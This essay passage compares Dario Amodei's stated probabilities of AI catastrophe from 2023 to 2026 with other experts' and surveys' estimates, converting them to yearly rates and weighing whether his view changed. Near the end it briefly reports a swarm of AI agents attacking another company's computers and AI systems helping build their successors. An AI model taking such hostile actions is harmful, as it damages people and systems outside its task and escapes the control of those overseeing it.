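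The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) spent months debating risks up to 2100. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is closer to the outcome Amodei was estimating. The median was 12 percent for the experts and about 2 percent for the superforecasters.

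In December 2024, Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times. That is the bottom of his earlier range, but over a third of the time, so at a constant rate the yearly risk is about three times that of 10 percent over thirty years. However, he was agreeing that someone else's figure was reasonable, and he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

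In October 2023, the month of Amodei's podcast, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and tested whether a time limit affected the answers. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added the words "within the next 100 years". The results of the survey, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). IFLScience reported 5 percent for both versions, which was the median, though the outlet called it the mean.

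The researchers may have ignored the time limit, or rounding their answers may have hidden a small difference. But the result also makes sense if they took the limit seriously. In that survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. If most of the risk comes in the decades around that date, a limit in the 2120s excludes very little of it. Amodei expects powerful AI much sooner, so his estimates for "ever" and "this century" would differ even less. A limit of five or ten years could change his answer.

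AI Impacts collected the answers to its next survey in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the median answer to the question without a time limit had doubled to 10 percent, and that the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 26 percent of the researchers gave a probability of 25 percent or more. Amodei's 25 percent would be towards the high end of expert opinion, but well within its range, if he had been answering the same question. About one in ten of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

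The survey's forecast for machines that outperform people at everything had moved forward to 2042. Two people can give the same probability with no time limit and expect the danger at very different times. If both say 25 percent, a researcher who expects such machines in 2042 may see little risk before 2036, while someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 may see most of the risk before 2036. The dates also depend heavily on the wording of the question. The survey's forecast for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098.

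A forecast may state its period and still not be comparable to the others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about harms within five years, but its top category, "catastrophic" harm, started at about a million deaths, far fewer than would end a civilisation.

Here are the dated estimates next to Amodei's, with each total converted to a constant yearly rate. For the reasons above, the rates are only useful for rough comparison.

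| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent disempowerment by AI | To 2070 | About 5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3 percent | 0.04 percent |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38 percent | 0.005 percent |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5 percent | 0.05 percent |
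| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10 to 20 percent | 0.4 to 0.7 percent |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10 percent | Over 1 percent |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25 percent | Unknown |

News articles usually print only the names and the probabilities. In its article on the extinction debate, Axios gave a period for Hubinger's estimate but not for Hinton's, Musk's or Amodei's, and a reader could easily conclude that Amodei was the most worried of the four. Whether he was more worried than Hubinger depends on the period he had in mind. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over 27 years has the same yearly rate as 10 percent over ten years, which was Hubinger's minimum. Amodei saw more danger per year than that if he meant a period shorter than 27 years, and less if he meant the rest of the century. Hubinger was also counting only extinction,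 so his estimate for everything Amodei would describe as going "really, really badly" should be higher than the one he gave.

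## Whether the 2025 figure marks a change of view

Amodei's two figures are almost as hard to compare with each other as with other people's estimates. In 2023 he gave a range of 10 to 25 percent, and in 2025 he gave a single figure of 25 percent. He seems to have become more worried, because 25 percent is above the 17.5 percent midpoint of the earlier range, but it is also the top of that range, so he may not have changed his mind.

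At least five explanations are possible, and more than one of them could be true.

The simplest explanation is that Amodei's view did not change, since 25 percent is within his earlier range of 10 to 25 percent. If so, he would be expected to accept the full range again later, or to treat 25 percent as a number he had already given.

Amodei's estimate may have risen. The best evidence would be Amodei saying that he used to give a lower figure and explaining what had changed, perhaps that AI was improving faster than he expected or that governments were doing less. He wants people to take these risks seriously, so it would have been useful to tell a Washington audience that he had become more worried, but Axios doesn't quote him saying anything like that.

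Amodei may have been counting more outcomes in 2025 than before. Things could go "really, really badly" without going wrong "on the scale of human civilization", for example if one dictatorship used AI to keep its own people under permanent surveillance. If he put outcomes like that at 7.5 percent and a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 17.5 percent, he would get 25 percent without being more worried than before. A separate 2025 figure for extinction or collapse would help to test this, but he didn't give one at the summit.

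The two figures may assume different conditions or cover different periods. In 2023 he might have averaged over possible safety efforts, and in 2025 he might have assumed that nobody would do more. Or the first figure might have covered the years to 2030 and the second the whole transition to powerful AI. This explanation would be more likely if he had attached an "if" or a date to either figure, but he did not. He later said that he generally used to talk in "unconditional probabilities", which also counts against a changed condition.

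Amodei may instead have been speaking loosely. VandeHei asked for his number on stage, and a quarter is an easy number to say. His estimate had already shifted once, from "maybe 10% or 20%" in July 2023 to 10 to 25 percent that October, and in the quoted remarks he gave no reason for the difference. An unexplained change of five points is consistent with rounding.

### What a range can mean

Whether "25 percent" is a change also depends on what Amodei meant by "somewhere between 10 percent and 25 percent".

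Some philosophers and statisticians think a belief can be imprecise, so that no single number describes it. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens. Someone with an imprecise belief of 10 to 25 percent would buy it for 10 cents or less, sell it for 25 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. If their belief later became exactly 25 percent, they would pay 20 cents for a ticket they would have turned down before, so their view would have changed. But if an interviewer insisted on one number, they could name any number in the range without changing their belief, and in that case Amodei would have picked the highest.

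A range can also express doubt about one's own estimate. A person who hasn't thought a question through may say "10 to 25 percent" because he expects his estimate to fall in that range if he spends a month on it. His best single estimate is then near the middle, say 17.5 percent, and a later "25 percent" is a rise of 7.5 points.

A rise from 17.5 to 25 percent would not take much evidence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds of catastrophe would go from 0.175 / 0.825, or 0.21, to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. New evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely it is in a world heading for catastrophe to how likely it is in a safe one. Here that ratio would need to be about 1.6, and two years of news about AI could easily include evidence that strong. For someone who started at 10 percent, the ratio would need to be 3.

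Alternatively, the two ends of the range may be estimates of different outcomes. Amodei might have put extinction at 10 percent and any civilisation-scale catastrophe, including extinction, at 25 percent. His 2025 figure, which was for things going "really, really badly", would then roughly match his earlier estimate for the broader category, and his view would not have changed.

His phrasing in 2023 makes this last meaning the least likely. He named one outcome and put his chance of it "somewhere between" two numbers. Someone with two outcomes in mind would more naturally have given a number for each. It is harder to tell whether his belief was imprecise or he was unsure of his estimate, and few people on a podcast would have made the distinction.

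### The figures in between and afterwards

Amodei appeared on Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast, on 28 February 2025, about halfway between the first figure and his 2026 interviews. The show notes for the episode, *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025), mention his hopes and fears for the next two years but no probability of catastrophe.

In June 2025, Axios reported that Amodei was "on the record" at 10 to 25 percent, so his old range was still being cited three months before the summit. The same column then restated it as "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance" that AI wipes out the species, which lowered the top of the range from 25 to 20 percent and changed the outcome from catastrophe to extinction.

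Axios added in its September article that Amodei had been on the record with 25 percent in the past, but didn't say when. He may have given 25 percent alone on an earlier occasion, though the June column would probably have included it if he had. More likely, Axios reported only the top of his 10 to 25 percent range, as people often do with such figures. The remark is therefore some evidence that Axios saw nothing new in the number, and very little evidence about what Amodei believed.

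That summer Amodei also estimated the chance that AI progress would stall, and this figure could easily be mistaken for his 25 percent estimate of catastrophe. On the Big Technology podcast, released on 30 July, seven weeks before the summit, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that there was "maybe 20 or 25% chance" that AI models would stop improving within the next two years (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). In that case, he said, his warnings would look silly and everyone would make fun of him.

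The podcast contains some evidence that Amodei's estimate really rose. He told Kantrowitz that he had "started to become more confident" about the progress of the underlying technology. A forecaster who puts the risk at 25 percent if powerful AI arrives has to raise her overall estimate if she becomes more confident that it will arrive. If her confidence goes from 70 to 90 percent, her overall estimate goes from 17.5 to 22.5 percent, even though she thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before.

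But Amodei also said he had been issuing so many warnings because, as AI systems grew more powerful, he wanted to say what he believed "more forcefully, more publicly". The change from "10 to 25 percent" to "25 percent" could therefore reflect a more forceful way of talking about the risk rather than a new view of it.

The most useful evidence comes from after the summit. In a Bloomberg interview in the spring of 2026, Emily Chang told Amodei that he had said there was "roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse". According to the transcript in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he replied that "that probability" comes from a simple recipe of the technology itself, the many countries in the world, and the many companies in an economy, where new ones replace any that drop out. If he had moved to 25 percent in 2025, he could have said then that 10 was now too low, but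 he explained why the old range made sense.

However, he was answering a question about whether something Anthropic built might cause the collapse, and people being interviewed often leave a number unchallenged so they can answer the main question. He never said the two figures himself, so "reaffirmed", the word used in the published summary of the extended interview, is too strong. The summary of the shorter version, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), which Bloomberg released a week earlier, has no figure for catastrophe.

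The number 25 comes up once more in that exchange, in a comparison with flying. In the transcript, Amodei says that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, and Chang replies that "25% is too high". The speaker labels may be wrong, because Amodei's next line, about making "that probability much, much lower", follows more naturally if he had also said that 25 percent was too high. Whoever said it, the sentence was about a plane and at most applied the top of Chang's range to AI, so it isn't a second case of Amodei giving 25 percent as his own estimate.

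Here are the figures in order.

| Date | Figure | What it refers to | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | That this "will go wrong" | Amodei |
| October 2023 | 10 to 25 percent | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Amodei |
| June 2025 | 10 to 25 percent | AI destroying humanity | Axios, describing his past statements |
| July 2025 | 20 or 25 percent | Models stop improving within two years | Amodei |
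| September 2025 | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | Amodei |
| Spring 2026 | 10 to 25 percent | "Civilizational collapse" | Chang, without objection from Amodei |
| September 2026 | 10 percent | An example of a bare probability | Amodei |

The 10 to 25 percent range appears both before and after the single 25 percent figure. This suggests that Amodei's view stayed about the same and that he gave the top of his range when VandeHei asked for a number. He may still have become somewhat more worried. If his estimate rose from 17 to 22 percent, for example, he could have rounded it up to 25 on stage and still accepted the old range a few months later.

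He also told Chang that AI was "getting to be a bigger and bigger risk", and later that he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through. Both can be true if the danger is closer and people have become better at dealing with it, but we can't tell from them whether his overall estimate had risen or fallen.

### Two years without a catastrophe

The passage of time makes it harder to say that nothing changed. Suppose that in October 2023 the top of Amodei's range meant a 25 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, at a constant yearly rate of 2.8 percent. By the autumn of 2025, two of those years had passed without a catastrophe and eight were left. The chance of one in the remaining eight years is

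1 − 0.75^(8/10) = 0.206

or 20.6 percent. The bottom of the range falls too, from 10 to about 8 percent. So if he had kept the same end date and the same view of the danger, his range in 2025 would have been about 8 to 21 percent, and 25 percent would have been outside it. With an end date of December 2030, the top of the range would have fallen even further, to 19 percent.

Someone who gives 25 percent both times for the same ten-year period must therefore have received worse news in between. In this example, the yearly rate for the remaining years would have to be 3.5 percent, about a quarter higher than before.

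But the end date may move. If a person always means "within the next ten years", an estimate given in 2023 runs to 2033 and one given in 2025 runs to 2035. That person could say 25 percent both times without having learned anything new.

If Amodei had no end date in mind, or meant the transition to powerful AI, two years without a catastrophe also make little difference to the estimate. In the example where the yearly risk rises and falls over eight years, the risk totals 25 percent. If those years start in 2028, there is no risk in 2024 or 2025, and the forecast is 25 percent in both 2023 and 2025. His statements fit the transition better than a fixed deadline, so his 25 percent estimate in 2025 is not good evidence that he thought the danger had grown.

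Two years without a catastrophe are also only weak evidence that a forecaster has overestimated the danger. If she thinks a ten-year risk of 10 percent and one of 25 percent are equally likely, those two years lower the chance that the higher one is right from 50 to 49 percent. The drop should be even smaller if most of the danger lies in systems that nobody has built yet.

### The changing safety baseline

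The safety efforts that Amodei might have been assuming also changed over the years. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "ditching its core safety promise" for standards it called "non-binding but publicly declared". A day earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the loss of a $200 million contract unless it removed some of its safeguards. A source told CNN that the policy change and the threat were unrelated. The business professor Scott Galloway argued on the programme that almost every other AI company was also choosing growth over safety.

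Anthropic's pledge to pause was in force when Amodei gave both figures, so its later withdrawal can't explain the difference between them. The withdrawal does matter to anyone who now quotes the 25 percent as the risk "if current safety efforts continue", because in September 2025 those efforts included the pledge. If the pledge lowered the risk by two percentage points, an estimate that assumes current efforts continue would now be 27 percent, even if his view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed.

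Other efforts increased. In the spring of 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic was holding back its model Mythos from public release because the model could find security flaws. Amodei told Chang that this had "really hampered us commercially". In September, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we will do the same", as DNA India reported. Anthropic had dropped one written commitment and added another, and it is hard to say whether the total effort had gone up or down.

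A conditional estimate therefore needs a date for its condition as well as for its outcome. "If present efforts continue" means that companies keep doing what they are doing when the phrase is used, so a speaker who used it in October 2023 and repeats it now is making a different forecast.

Overall forecasts avoid this problem because they already average over what companies may do later. A forecaster who gave 25 percent in 2025 should have allowed for some chance that Anthropic would drop its pledge and some chance that it would let in evaluators. As each happens, she adjusts her estimate a little, and the adjustments may partly cancel out. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai has argued, according to Axios, that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally to prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, an overall forecast could stay near 25 percent for years while the danger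 and the effort against it both grow.

### "Not all that high"

In September 2026, Cooper asked Amodei for the chance that AI could kill all humans. Amodei said that there was some chance of things going wrong but that it was "not all that high", which sounds like a lower estimate. Whether he was giving his present view depends on where one sentence in his answer ends and the next begins.

The Tribune prints the passage as one long sentence, in which Amodei calls unconditional probabilities "an easy way to express" and, after only a comma, goes on to "I think there's some chance" and then to "not all that high". Everything after "express" may be what he had used the old numbers to express. If so, he was explaining that by "10 to 25 percent" he meant some chance, but not all that high. That would show how he regarded his past figures, but not what his estimate was in 2026.

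NDTV puts a full stop after "express", so "I think there's some chance that things will go wrong" is a new sentence, followed by "But it's not all that high". With that punctuation, Amodei seems to be stating what he thinks now.

Hindustan Times and DNA India have the same full stops as NDTV, but their wording matches NDTV's so closely that all three probably used the same transcript, so their agreement is weak evidence for its punctuation. The grammar slightly favours The Tribune's version, since "an easy way to express" needs an object. But speakers often abandon sentences halfway through, and the present tense of "I think" fits both versions.

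Even if the remark described his present view, it would be weak evidence that his estimate had fallen. "Not all that high" might suggest a figure below 25 percent, since most people would call a one in four chance of disaster high, but Cooper had asked about the death of everyone. Someone who puts extinction at 5 percent and things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent could call the chance of extinction "not all that high" without having changed either number. Amodei had also just said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, who had resigned because he thought the danger was so great.

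The 10 percent in the same 2026 answer doesn't show a fall from the 2025 figure of 25 percent either, since it was only an example. It may have echoed Hubinger's estimate, which International Business Times included in its account of what led to Cooper's question.

### Changing his mind about slowing down

In 2026 Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking the whole industry for one. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported his claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he gave no new probability.

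In an interview with CBS that weekend, Amodei said he didn't think he had fully grasped what such fast progress would really be like, according to a Turkish newspaper report, Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*. He called the speed a warning sign that the industry should slow down, but said it was no reason to panic and shut everything down, and that the benefits of AI still outweighed its risks. His surprise at the pace may have raised his estimate of the risk, but he didn't say that it had.

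A person can come to favour a slowdown without becoming more pessimistic, because the decision depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk. Suppose someone thought in 2023 that the risk was 25 percent at full speed and 24 percent with a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. In 2026 she still thinks the risk is 25 percent at full speed, but now thinks a slowdown would cut it to 15 percent. She has good reason to oppose the pause in 2023 and support the slowdown in 2026.

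Amodei had described a rule like this to Chang in the Bloomberg interview a few months earlier. He said people have to ask "is this a time to slow down?" at each stage of AI's progress, and he expected they would need to put more controls on the technology as it advanced. He may have followed that rule from the start and reached a different answer in September because the facts had changed.

Those facts could also have changed his estimate. AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of agents had attacked another company's computers, which could have made him more worried. But Altman and Musk had backed his proposal within hours, and he told Cooper that this was "a positive sign" for the plan. If he believed that the danger and people's willingness to act had both increased, his overall estimate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.
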